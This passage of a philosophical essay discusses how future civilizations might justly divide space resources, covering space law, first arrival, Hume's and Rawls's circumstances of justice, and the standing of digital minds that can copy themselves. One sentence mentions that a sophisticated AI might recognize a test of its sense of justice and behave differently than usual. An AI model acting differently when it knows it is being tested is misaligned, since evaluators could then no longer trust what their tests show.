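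Steiner's equal shares seem the best of the three starting points for dividing the surplus. Risse's view doesn't settle which of two linear civilizations should get a galaxy they both want, and Nozick's favours whoever takes it first, subject to compensation. People with satiable doctrines could still trade away most of their shares.

### The Outer Space Treaty

Existing space law gives all states open access to space but does not divide it among them. The main text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I requires the exploration and use of space to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of economic or scientific development, and makes this activity "the province of all mankind". All states are free to explore and use space "without discrimination of any kind", as equals and subject to international law, with free access to every area of celestial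 bodies. The article also guarantees freedom of scientific investigation.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty provides that outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national ...".

States and companies may not own the Moon, and the main dispute is over whether they may own what they dig out of it. Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* describes a 2015 US law that recognizes citizens' rights to resources they recover in space but denies that this gives the United States sovereignty over any celestial body. The Artemis Accords, non-binding guidelines that the US launched in 2020, take the same view of extraction and also allow "safety zones" around lunar operations. According to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*, 76 countries have signed the Accords, 17 of them in 2026, though critics believe the Accords let countries claim lunar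 resources against the spirit of the treaty. The 1979 Moon Agreement is closer to Risse's view, since it makes lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind" and would put mining under international management. According to Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, only 17 countries accepted it. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not.

Governments still disagree about space law. In April 2026, Iran told the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee that Articles I and II prohibit appropriation by private entities and individuals as well as by states (Iran 2026). According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Outer Space*), another delegation called the current legal framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements on fundamental issues.

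A UN working group is trying to agree on recommended principles for space resources. In October 2025 it was considering a clause under which extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, one of the proposals on which it had not reached a common understanding (Space Renaissance International, *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, 2025). *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the chair published a consolidated draft in September 2026, ahead of the subcommittee's session in April 2027. The principles would not be binding, and states may still change them. On 6 September 2026, President Trump posted that "The Moon Is Ours". The post does not give the United States title under the treaty.

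The distinction between owning a place and owning what is extracted from it makes some sense for a lunar mine, because the Moon is still there afterwards, but much less for a civilization that dismantles planets for building material. If extraction never counts as appropriation, an expanding civilization could consume an entire star system without claiming any territory. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025) includes bracketed wording, not yet agreed, that would exclude solar energy from the definition of resources. The principles would then not cover the most important resource of a civilization that lives on starlight.

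The treaty also binds states, which must authorize and supervise private activity in space. A state can withdraw with one year's notice, far less time than a voyage between stars would take.

### Bostrom and Shulman's minimum shares

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that existing territorial and property arrangements "do not offer a stable framework" because the overwhelming majority of future resources and populations lie in space, even counting only the Solar System. Growing populations of robots and digital minds could make those resources valuable quickly, and a society with access to them might soon dwarf other societies. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over space resources and of unsafe AI development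 in pursuit of them.

They also suggest minimum levels for humanity's share of a good outcome, and describe the case for each as plausible but weaker than the one before:

- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, including the option to develop beyond present human limits.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming there are no extraterrestrial claimants.
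- Present humanity controls a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, with a broad distribution.

These levels differ more than they may seem to. If eight billion people each received a quadrillionth of the total, together they would receive 0.0008% of it. If they instead divided 10% equally, each would get 12,500 quadrillionths. Even one quadrillionth would be a million stars if the accessible universe contains 10²¹ stars, so one founder of the settled civilization would be entitled to far more than her whole civilization wants.

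Bostrom and Shulman propose these figures very tentatively and do not derive them from a theory of ownership. A minimum of this kind is attractive partly because it takes so few resources away from linear doctrines. If 0.0008% goes to present people, 99.9992% remains for other purposes. But a minimum does not determine who should get the rest, and two linear civilizations could still fight over it.

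### First arrival as a title

One simple rule gives a galaxy to whoever gets there first, but this could let the first arrivals set the rules for everyone else. The problem is worse between galaxies than on the Moon, where Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns of the same risk and recommends agreeing on rules before anyone marks out an area.

If galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, an expanding civilization could gain the whole reachable universe by leaving one year before the others, provided all ships start from the same place and travel at the same speed. If later ships are faster, they can arrive first despite leaving later. A ship that leaves ten years late at 80% of the speed of light overtakes one travelling at 50% after about 13 light-years. Neither an earlier departure nor a faster ship seems like a good reason to own nearly everything.

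The rule of first occupancy is easy to apply and encourages people to use galaxies before they pass out of reach, but even its traditional defenders attached conditions to it. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted a right of first occupancy only if the land is uninhabited, the occupant takes no more than he needs to live, and he works the land instead of performing an empty ceremony. He mocked the idea that the explorer Balboa could stand on a beach and claim the South Sea and all of South America for Spain. The settled civilization easily meets Rousseau's conditions, but the expanding civilization does not, unless its doctrine's unlimited demand for resources counts as a need.

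Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that someone who claims a thing imposes a duty on everyone else to leave it alone, and that one person's will cannot do this conclusively. In his view, ownership is only provisional until people share a legal order. Civilizations may be too far apart to create such an order after they settle, so they would have to agree on the terms before they leave.

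The July 2025 draft by Freeland and Ahmed contains a modest version of such terms, under which states should give due regard to the interests of those that cannot yet take part in space resource activities but may wish to later. The expanding civilization's due regard would have to include leaving some galaxies alone, since latecomers can't use a galaxy it has already consumed.

First arrival is easier to defend as a way of choosing which galaxies each civilization gets once the parties have fixed the size of each share. If each of the four civilizations had a quarter, the expanding civilization could leave early and pick its quarter first, perhaps compensating the others for taking nearer galaxies. The other three quarters would stay reserved for their owners, however long they took to set out.

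Such an agreement would not bind a civilization that arose independently and already lived in one of those galaxies. If arriving first gave a valid claim, that civilization would have the better claim there, and settlers who had relied on the same rule to exclude latecomers could hardly deny it.

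## Scarcity and equality of power as conditions of justice

Nobody would need a rule about who owns which galaxy if everyone already had as much as they could use. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice* (1751) that rules of justice are useful only under certain conditions, and that they bind nobody where they are useless. Rawls adopted most of this account and called the conditions the *circumstances of justice*. Two of them, scarcity and equality of power, might not hold in a universe divided among civilizations. Resources might be so plentiful that nobody has to compete for them, and one civilization might become so strong that the others could do nothing to it.

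### Hume's conditions and Rawls's restatement

Eleven years earlier, Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740) had divided the good things people have into three kinds. Nobody can take away a person's inner satisfaction. Other people can damage someone's body but don't gain its advantages by doing so. External possessions are less secure, because a thief can carry them off undamaged and there are too few of them to satisfy everyone's desires and needs.

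This would cause little trouble if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Hume points out that most heads of families spend most of their money on their wives and children, but this generosity sets families against one another almost as much as selfishness would. People therefore need a convention that leaves everyone in secure possession of what they have. They can create it without exchanging promises, just as two people can row a boat together without doing so. Each person leaves the other's goods alone, expecting the other to do the same.

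In *Of Justice*, Hume tests this explanation by taking each condition to an extreme. If goods were unlimited, or if everyone loved everyone else as themselves, nobody would have invented property. Under extreme scarcity or among lawless people, the rules of justice lapse because they can no longer do any good. Survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it, and a good man among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can find. Hume thinks justice is useful only between these extremes, where ordinary life lies.

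Rawls said that he was adding nothing essential to Hume. Even so, section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* arranges the conditions differently, separating facts about people's situation from facts about the people themselves:

- *Objective conditions.* Many people live in the same territory at the same time. Their physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and the others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are moderately scarce, so cooperation is neither superfluous nor bound to fail.
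- *Subjective conditions.* People's needs are similar or complementary enough for cooperation to benefit them all, but they have different plans of life and therefore make conflicting claims. Their knowledge and judgment are limited, and they hold different religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

Rawls does not list selfishness among the conditions of justice. He observes that the ideals of saints can conflict as sharply as any other interests, and that disputes about justice would disappear only among saints who shared one ideal. His list suits value civilizations better than Hume's. The expanding civilization may be completely unselfish, since it wants stars for the sake of minds that do not exist yet, but it still competes with anyone who wants the same stars for another purpose.

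The condition that the parties share a territory fails after a separation. This probably matters less than it seems to, because sharing a territory matters mainly in that it lets the parties interfere with each other, and two civilizations that can reach the same galaxy can do that too. Rawls's later *Justice as Fairness* lists moderate scarcity and the need for social cooperation as the objective conditions, and leaves out equality of power. Its discussion is mostly about the subjective conditions, the main one now being reasonable pluralism.

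### Enough for needs and enough for aims

Hume imagines a world of abundance where the weather is always mild, wild plants are delicious and nobody has to work. If someone took an object of mine in such a world, I could reach out and get another just as good, so dividing things into mine and yours would serve no purpose.

Whether a large universe would end scarcity depends on whether "enough" means enough for everyone's needs or enough for everyone's aims.

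A single star could easily meet the energy needs of a population like ours. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If ten billion people each used 100 kilowatts, around ten times what an average American uses now, they would need 10¹⁵ watts in total. The Sun emits about 380 billion times that.

To compare the two kinds of abundance, let *R* be the total amount of reachable resources, let *nᵢ* be what civilization *i* needs for its members to live well, and let *aᵢ* be the amount beyond which its doctrine has no use for more. Then:

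- There is enough for everyone's needs if *n₁* + *n₂* + … ≤ *R*.
- There is enough for everyone's aims if *a₁* + *a₂* + … ≤ *R*.

If every doctrine were satiable, a big enough universe would meet both conditions. But *a* is infinite for a linear doctrine, so if anyone holds one, no finite *R* meets the second condition. Even with a billion times as many galaxies, the expanding civilization would still have a use for the settled civilization's star.

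*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) draws a similar distinction for economies on Earth. People usually call an economy "post-scarcity" if it produces everything people need in such abundance that the goods are free. Economists, however, call a resource scarce as long as using it for one purpose means giving up another. Scarcity in that sense has persisted despite an enormous rise in living standards, because people must still choose, for instance, between spending a hundred million dollars on training an AI system and spending it on relieving hunger.

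Hume's exemption from justice seems to require the more demanding kind of abundance. In the *Treatise*, Hume measures scarcity against people's "wants and desires", and the inhabitants of his imagined paradise have everything their "most voracious appetites" could want. Someone who thinks justice will become obsolete once everybody is healthy and well housed is therefore using a much lower threshold than Hume's.

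The lower threshold could still be right. Claims to a surplus are less urgent than claims to food, and we might doubt that anyone is wronged by having only one star. But two linear civilizations could fight over the surplus, and a war could destroy things that people need. This is a good reason to keep some rules of justice for the surplus, even if breaking them is less serious than letting someone starve.

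Needs can also catch up with resources. In the example above, the population could double 38 times before it outgrew the Sun's output. The settled civilization can avoid this by keeping its population steady, but the expanding civilization deliberately creates new minds, each with its own needs. A rule that met needs before anything else would then give most of the universe to whoever created the largest number of needy minds, unless the parties agreed on population sizes beforehand.

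Property rules can differ by resource, however. Hume notes that where land is plentiful and water is scarce, a community may recognize property in water and none in land. He also observes that defenders of the freedom of the seas rely on the fact that one ship's passage leaves the sea just as useful to the next. Civilizations could likewise leave scientific knowledge in common, and perhaps let ships pass freely through each other's territory, but they would need to divide matter and energy.

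Some things would stay scarce even if every doctrine were satiable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* gives the *Mona Lisa* and physical space on Earth as examples of things nobody can make more of. For civilizations that began on Earth, the planet itself and disputed holy places such as the Temple Mount would be scarce in the same way.

### Whether justice depends on these conditions

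So far we have assumed that justice needs scarcity and considered only whether scarcity will last. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), G. A. Cohen questions how much such conditions matter. He argues that whenever a fact supports a principle, some further principle explains why the fact supports it. For example, we might say that people should keep their promises because others could not otherwise carry out their projects. This is a reason only if we should help people carry out their projects, and that principle does not depend on the fact about promises. Cohen concludes that our most basic principles do not rest on facts.

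The limited number of galaxies may likewise be a reason to divide them equally, but perhaps only because nobody should have less than others through bad luck. That principle would also hold in a universe with unlimited galaxies, although nobody there would have to act on it. On Cohen's view, then, Hume and Rawls describe when people have to act on justice, which doesn't settle what justice is.

Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, replies that any plausible account of how people deliberate must guide their actions and be guided by the world. He treats the circumstances of justice as features of the world that no plausible theory of justice can idealize away, so they can help justify its principles.

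This is a reasonable demand for a theory meant to decide how to divide galaxies among civilizations. A theory that ignored the finite size of the reachable universe would be useless for that purpose. But equality of power less clearly belongs among the fixed features. It has held approximately between individual humans because even a strong person is vulnerable while asleep, and there is no similar reason to expect it between civilizations.

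In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, David Estlund (2016) separates three questions that the word "circumstances" conflates: when people need rules of justice, when such rules would emerge, and when the standard of justice applies. He grants that Hume may be right about how the rules emerge, but argues that justice can apply where nobody needs rules and none exist.

The argument starts from the fact that one standard can guide behaviour in several ways. A society may have a *rule* with penalties for breaking it. It may have a *convention*, which people follow without penalties as long as most others do. Or people may have the right *motives*, and act as the rule would have required without any rule. In the third case, people don't need courts or treaties, but they still comply with the standard, so it would be odd to conclude that justice no longer applies to them.

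Estlund therefore denies that justice requires any moral failing. He accepts that justice isn't a standard for a situation in which nothing sets people's interests or opinions at odds, just as efficiency isn't a standard for someone's health. But people without any moral defect can disagree. The members of one civilization might want to fill a galaxy with happy minds, while those of another think it should be left wild. Even if neither side is greedy and both would give up their own comfort for others, they still need to know how to settle the matter fairly. If they all have the right motives, they will do so without a treaty.

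Even people who agreed about values might still need justice. *On the Circumstances of Justice* (2016) attributes this need to the impossibility of gathering in one place all the knowledge relevant to using the fruits of cooperation, rather than to limited generosity. Distance would make the problem worse. Even a perfectly benevolent council could not know what a colony a thousand light-years away needs, because its latest information would be a thousand years old and its instructions would take at least another thousand years to arrive. This is a reason to give the colony control over resources of its own.

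### Creatures too weak to resist

Equality of power raises a harder problem. Hume imagines a rational species living among us but so weak in body and mind that its members "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He says the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could have no rights or property against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we permitted it.

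The reasoning behind this, often called the exclusion argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. Rules of justice bind people only where it is useful to observe them.
2. They are useful because each side gains from the other's restraint.
3. The strong gain nothing from the restraint of creatures who could never harm them anyway.
4. So the strong are under no duty of justice to these creatures, whatever they owe them out of compassion.

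In *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, Andreou (2017) adds to the objections to a related argument that justice requires a conflict of ends, suitable scarcity and rough equality of power. The best-known objections come from Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry argues that people ordinarily regard justice as especially relevant where power is very unequal. He also finds a conflict in Rawls's theory, which requires rough equality of strength before it applies, even though the original position prevents people from using superior strength to get better terms.

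Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) is about people with severe disabilities, people born in poor countries, and non-human animals. She thinks social contract theories confuse who designs the principles with whom the principles are for. Even if only parties of similar strength would negotiate, they could do so on behalf of others. Applied to a division of the universe, this means that a civilization may be absent from the talks because it can't threaten anyone, but that doesn't show that the negotiators may ignore it.

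Defenders of Hume often answer that humanity, his term for concern about the happiness and misery of others, still protects the weak. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds this protection insufficient. She argues that people can feel humanity toward distant strangers who do not know they exist, but mostly act on it for those close to them, and are not considered vicious for doing no more.

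Hume's example supports her. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they colonized tempted them to think they stood above those peoples as humans stand above animals, and that they then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The safeguard failed where power was most unequal, which is where the exclusion argument relies on it.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that self-interested people have reason to accept moral constraints because everyone does better when everyone accepts them. Gauthier accepts that a morality with this basis excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. His theory also gives the strong no reason to refrain from coercing the weak if they do best by coercion.

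Gauthier has a good reason to limit justice to people who have something to offer. He wants an argument that could move someone with no prior concern for others, and such an argument can't appeal to the interests of people who have nothing to offer. But this limit is a serious drawback when civilizations divide resources. It would leave out the excluded members of the hierarchical civilization if their rulers had no use for them, and probably digital minds that depend on a host's hardware. Someone who asks what would be fair, rather than what would motivate an egoist, doesn't need to accept it.

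Hope defends Hume differently, by denying that Hume's account of the circumstances of justice assumes that justice is mutual advantage. If this is right, Hume can hold that justice responds to scarcity and limited generosity without holding that each party must gain from it. This seems plausible for those two conditions, but it is harder to reconcile with the passage about the weak creatures, where Hume's only reason for denying them justice is that the strong suffer no inconvenience from using their power.

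A related defence reinterprets the kind of power that matters. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that critics usually attribute to Hume a less plausible account of the circumstances of justice than he held, and considers whether the relevant condition is rough equality of physical power or interdependence. Hume's remarks on women give some support to interdependence. He thinks that men everywhere are strong enough, acting together, to keep women in subjection, but that women commonly break up this alliance and come to share in the rights of society. They do so without becoming physically stronger, because men's dependence on their company gives them another kind of power.

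Cruise also reads Hume as holding that justice consists of conventions that solve important shared problems in a way people would approve of from a general point of view, which corrects for each person's own position. On this reading, a convention by which the strong exploit the weak might be unjust, since people who considered the victims' interests would be unlikely to approve of it.

Interdependence protects many people whom a test of strength would exclude, such as a frail engineer whose knowledge everyone relies on. It is of little help to separate civilizations, because each can survive without the others. Hume says that when several families form a society "totally disjoined from all others", its rules lose their force beyond its borders, and that the boundaries of justice grow as societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage. A weak civilization that trades with a strong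 one would be inside these boundaries, but one that has nothing the strong civilization wants except its star would be outside them on either reading.

*The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor 2014) rejects the standard accounts partly because of whom they exclude. It proposes a different list that includes limited scarcity, limited human understanding and *solidarity*, which consists of a joint interest, identification with a group, a disposition to empathy and mutual trust. Weak people can have all the elements of solidarity, so they have a better chance of inclusion within a society, but civilizations that have never met have almost none of them. Taylor similarly argues that no theory of distributive justice fits the sharing of resources with future generations, and that we have imperfect moral duties to them instead. An imperfect duty leaves some choice about how and when to fulfil it,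 so it would give little protection to a civilization whose only star was about to be dismantled.

Estlund's distinctions provide the better answer to the exclusion argument. Estlund grants that mutual advantage may limit which rules people would actually establish, but denies that it limits which arrangements are just. The strong may never agree to rules that protect the weak, because they would gain nothing from them, but it doesn't follow that whatever the strong do without such rules is permissible. Inequality of power still matters in practice. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart lists approximate equality among the facts that make a system of mutual restraint possible, and observes that law works differently between states because some are so much stronger than others.

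### Being overtaken

Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to space resources could soon dwarf the others, and geometry supports this. If a civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. In ten times as long, it reaches about a thousand times as many stars, while a civilization that stays at home gains none.

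Suppose the settled civilization begins with a strength of 1,000 units, perhaps because it has much better weapons, and never grows. The expanding civilization gets one unit from each star it reaches. It travels at half the speed of light through a region like ours, with about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year.

| Years since departure | Distance reached | Strength of the expanding civilization | Strength of the settled civilization |
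|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 light-years | About 17 | 1,000 |
| 62 | 31 light-years | About 500 | 1,000 |
| 78 | 39 light-years | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 98 | 49 light-years | About 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 780 | 390 light-years | About 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are only illustrative, because building around a new star takes time and forces scattered over dozens of light-years are hard to assemble. But they show how briefly two such civilizations might be equals. If rough equality means that neither is more than twice as strong as the other, it lasts about 36 years.

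If justice applied only during those 36 years, it would not be unjust for the settled civilization to destroy the first colonies in year 20, or for the expanding civilization to take the settled civilization's star in year 780. Neither conclusion is believable, because the people on both sides have the same interests and moral powers throughout, and only the number of stars changes.

Hume's account may avoid the first conclusion, because his weak creatures could *never* make their resentment felt, whereas the early colonies will be able to retaliate within a century. The settled civilization therefore has a reason to treat them well from the start. But once the settled civilization has fallen behind for good, it becomes more and more like Hume's creatures. For a linear doctrine, its star is still worth having in year 780, when it would add only a millionth to what the expanding civilization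 already owns. If there were enough for everyone's aims, the settled civilization's weakness would be harmless, because nobody would have a motive to take its star.

The settled civilization can foresee all this, which makes the early period more dangerous. In Hume's account, people restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this expectation can fail between states. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't commit to not exploiting its future strength. Suppose the settled civilization would lose 5% of everything it values by striking in year 20 but would then be permanently safe, while waiting would mean a 10% chance of losing everything. Self-interest then favours the strike, and a promise from the expanding civilization would change this only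 if it reduced the chance of a later attack to below 5%.

Gauthier offers a partial solution. He argues that rational agents would choose to become people who keep fair agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, because others will only make agreements with those they can recognize as trustworthy. An expanding civilization that wanted to avoid an early attack would have a strong reason to become trustworthy and to let the settled civilization check that it had. But the check would also have to cover its descendants, who will control the fleets in year 780 and may not share its disposition.

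Rawls answers the moral question more directly, though not the problem of trust. In *The Law of Peoples*, the representatives who choose principles for relations between peoples don't know how strong their own people is. If they also didn't know whether their civilization was about to overtake another or be overtaken, they would want protection in both positions, so they would forbid both the strike in year 20 and the seizure in year 780.

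They would also limit what the settled civilization may demand while it is still ahead. Suppose it used its lead to confine the expanding civilization to twenty stars forever. The colonists' descendants could reasonably say that their ancestors accepted this only because they were weak. If it asked only for the safety of its own star and a reserve for latecomers, the descendants would have much less to complain about, because both sides could have accepted these terms without knowing which would be stronger.

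## Digital minds as citizens and as claimants

Most of the expanding civilization's future members would be digital, so any rule that gives people shares, votes or protection must specify which digital minds it covers and how to count them. Rawls's test for citizenship requires only the two moral powers, which are a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could have both powers without being conscious, although they do not think any current system has them. One objection is that Rawls wants citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them, which seems to require certain inner motives. They answer that Rawls draws this contrast to exclude people who comply only while it suits them. On this reading, citizens must be willing to keep complying when it goes against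 their interests. Developers could test this by putting an AI in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, though a sophisticated system might recognize the test and behave differently than usual.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel 2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would keep consciousness out of the definition of a citizen, because reasonable people disagree about what it is and which beings have it. But leaving it out is not neutral in its effects, because if a civilization of unconscious reasoners receives a galaxy, anyone who thinks that only experience has value will regard the galaxy as wasted. Schwitzgebel sees a dilemma whenever an AI's personhood is open to reasonable doubt, because treating it as a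 person may sacrifice real human interests for nothing, and refusing to may gravely wrong a person.

### Three digital minds

An uploaded human is the easiest case. Suppose a computer reproduces the workings of a woman's brain so closely that the resulting mind remembers her life and reasons as she did. If she had the two moral powers, so does the upload. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest a supporting principle in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The upload would need hardware repairs instead of health care, so Rawls's list of primary goods might not suit her as it stands.

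Rawls attributes the two moral powers to people over a complete life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that something lasting only a few minutes could be a person. An upload shouldn't be denied citizenship on these grounds just because someone deletes her after ten minutes. She had plans and could have carried them out, so it seems more accurate to describe deleting her as killing a citizen.

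An AI might understand fair terms and keep them even to its own disadvantage, but want only to map every star in its galaxy because its makers built it that way. Such an AI has a sense of justice, but it lacks part of the other moral power because it can't revise its ends, not because its makers chose them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that upbringing also limits which ways of life appeal to a human, and Rawls does not conclude that humans lack the power. But humans can revise the ends they grew up with, sometimes with great effort.

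On a strict reading, the mapping AI is not a citizen, but Rawls's reasons for requiring the second power mostly apply to it. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, if a being had no ends of its own, others would have no ends to advance or obstruct, so nobody would need to justify anything to it. The mapping AI does have an end, and others can obstruct it. Rawls also expects citizens to adjust their ends to the share they can fairly expect. The AI can't do this, but it can accept a fair share and tolerate the disappointment. That seems enough to make it a party to an agreement between civilizations, since the other parties mainly need to know that it will keep the terms.

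A digital mind might feel pleasure and pain but be unable to understand what fair terms are. It couldn't be a party to an agreement, but others might still owe it a great deal, as Rawls thinks we owe animals compassion and humanity, though not justice. The parties could also write protections for it into their terms, as Nussbaum's argument allows.

This distinction affects how much the expanding civilization can claim. If the happy minds it creates can feel bliss but can't reason about justice, they add to the good it does with its stars but not to its membership. Their suffering would still matter to everyone else.

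A society can also deny standing to digital minds that clearly qualify. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an AI whose cognitive makeup resembles that of an ordinary adult. She lives under the same kinds of legal and economic rules as everyone else, but she can't vote, own property or make contracts, and the company that runs her doesn't let her develop political views. Her position is like that of the excluded members of the hierarchical civilization. If she has the two moral powers, she is a full member of her society by Rawls's test. She would still qualify if the company prevented her from using those powers, because the test concerns capacities.

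### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A *super-patient* has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. Their paper is mostly about super-beneficiaries, because some philosophers deny that any being could have higher moral status than a human.

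Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They might think thousands of times faster than humans, feel more intense pleasure, or have desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also need less energy than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose in one example, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

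Shulman and Bostrom also include rapid reproduction on their list. The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being whose claims outweigh a human's with a large number of beings whose claims do so together. The difference is very important for Rawls. Suppose a single mind gets a million times as much happiness from a star as a human would. It would get an ordinary citizen's share, because Rawls distributes primary goods, not happiness, and holds that the strength of citizens' wants does not determine the weight of their claims. But a million minds that each get an ordinary amount of happiness are a million citizens if they have the two moral powers, and Rawls has to count all of them.

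Political liberalism can therefore resist super-beneficiaries much better than utilitarianism, but it has no similar defence against copying. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and qualify for it, an equal payment falls until no human can live on it. Democratic principles would also give the digital majority control over taxes and property law. In their later *Propositions*, they conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

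### Counting a population that can copy itself

Suppose the settled and expanding civilizations start with 1,000 members each and have to divide votes on a joint council. The settled civilization stays at 1,000, but each member of the expanding civilization copies herself until there are 1,000 of her, which brings its membership to a million.

| Rule | Settled civilization | Expanding civilization | Effect of copying | Effect of splitting |
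|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 0.1% | 99.9% | Raises a civilization's share | None |
| Equal shares per civilization | 50% | 50% | None | Raises a civilization's share |
| Equal shares per person alive on a fixed date before the copying | 50% | 50% | None after the date | None |

Dividing shares by population rewards whichever civilization copies itself fastest. If the settled civilization also copies itself to a million, each side is back at 50%, but each member has a thousandth of her original share, and there are 1,998,000 more minds to support. The expanding civilization might not have to support its copies for long, because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, artificial persons might be able to merge their duplicates back into one agent. A civilization could then copy itself before a vote and merge afterward.

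Counting civilizations removes this incentive but creates an incentive to split. If the expanding civilization declares itself to be ten civilizations, it gets ten of the eleven shares, or about 91%. The parties would need some test of whether the ten are independent. Even if no one cheats, the rule treats individuals unequally. Each member of the settled civilization has 0.05% of the votes, while each member of the expanding civilization has 0.00005%, a thousandth as much.

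Counting members as of a fixed date deals with both problems if nobody knows the date in advance. If the parties announced a future date, everyone would copy before it, so they should choose one that has already passed. They would also need to decide whether a stored mind that was not running on that date was alive. Otherwise, the expanding civilization could claim a million old backups as members. More seriously, a date from before anyone recognized digital minds as persons could leave them out permanently.

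Shulman and Bostrom suggest another solution, which is to make people who duplicate themselves share their vote with the copies. Each copy in the example would then have a thousandth of a vote, and the expanding civilization's total would stay at 50%. They argue that this need not discriminate against digital minds, because we would want similar limits on humans who could clone themselves at will. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, no welfare system could survive without restrictions on reproduction.

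This comparison with humans also shows that having children can pose the same difficulty as copying. A population that doubles every 25 years grows from 1,000 to more than a million in 250 years, a very short time compared with a voyage between galaxies. A rule that limited the shares of copies but gave every new child a full share would merely favour having children, the slower way to multiply.

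If a digital mind and its copies split one vote a thousand ways, each copy is still a person with both of Rawls's moral powers, and after a century she may disagree with her original about almost everything. Rawls could hardly accept giving her less political liberty than other members of her society. Separate civilizations can avoid this problem by using one rule to divide resources among themselves and another to assign votes within each civilization. Each civilization's share of resources could be based on its population on a past date, while all its members, including copies, get an equal vote. Making more copies would then not reduce other civilizations' shares.

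This arrangement disadvantages the copies, who did not choose to exist and have much less each than their neighbours. Schwitzgebel argues that people who create humanlike AI would owe it more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children, because they are responsible for its existence and largely for how well its life goes. His argument suggests that the founders who made the copies should be the first to make up for their disadvantage.

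All these rules depend on being able to count persons. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, as a person today is responsible for what she did years ago. If a thousand copies have identical thoughts, giving them one vote seems right. But a civilization that wanted more votes could easily make their thoughts differ by giving each copy slightly different experiences.

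*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), which discusses norms among the most advanced civilizations or other powerful beings in the cosmos, lists further possible units. There could be one vote per person, country, civilization, joule of free energy or int8 operation (a simple calculation on small whole numbers). Votes might also favour earlier civilizations, more powerful ones, or those with certain kinds of preferences.

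Most of these have obvious defects as rules for dividing the universe. Votes per joule would give the most influence over energy to whoever already had the most. Votes per calculation would reward running pointless calculations. Extra weight for earlier civilizations repeats the problems of first arrival, and extra weight for some preferences requires first judging which doctrines deserve it. Bostrom recommends none of these schemes, but argues that a newcomer should not insist on whichever one it finds fairest if an established order uses another. That advice does little to help parties who are creating the order themselves. They will find it much easier to agree before anyone has made copies.

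### Doctrines held by design

Suppose the expanding civilization designs each new mind to believe that a larger population is always better. Rawls asks people to respect one another's doctrines partly because their disagreement comes from the burdens of judgment, but the new minds' belief comes from their makers.

A doctrine that digital minds were designed to believe could still be reasonable, because other people might reach it by honest reasoning and hold it while respecting those who disagree. But the number of minds designed to believe it does not strengthen the case for it. A million copies that agree have not made a million independent judgments, and they lack the differences in experience that Rawls uses to explain disagreement.

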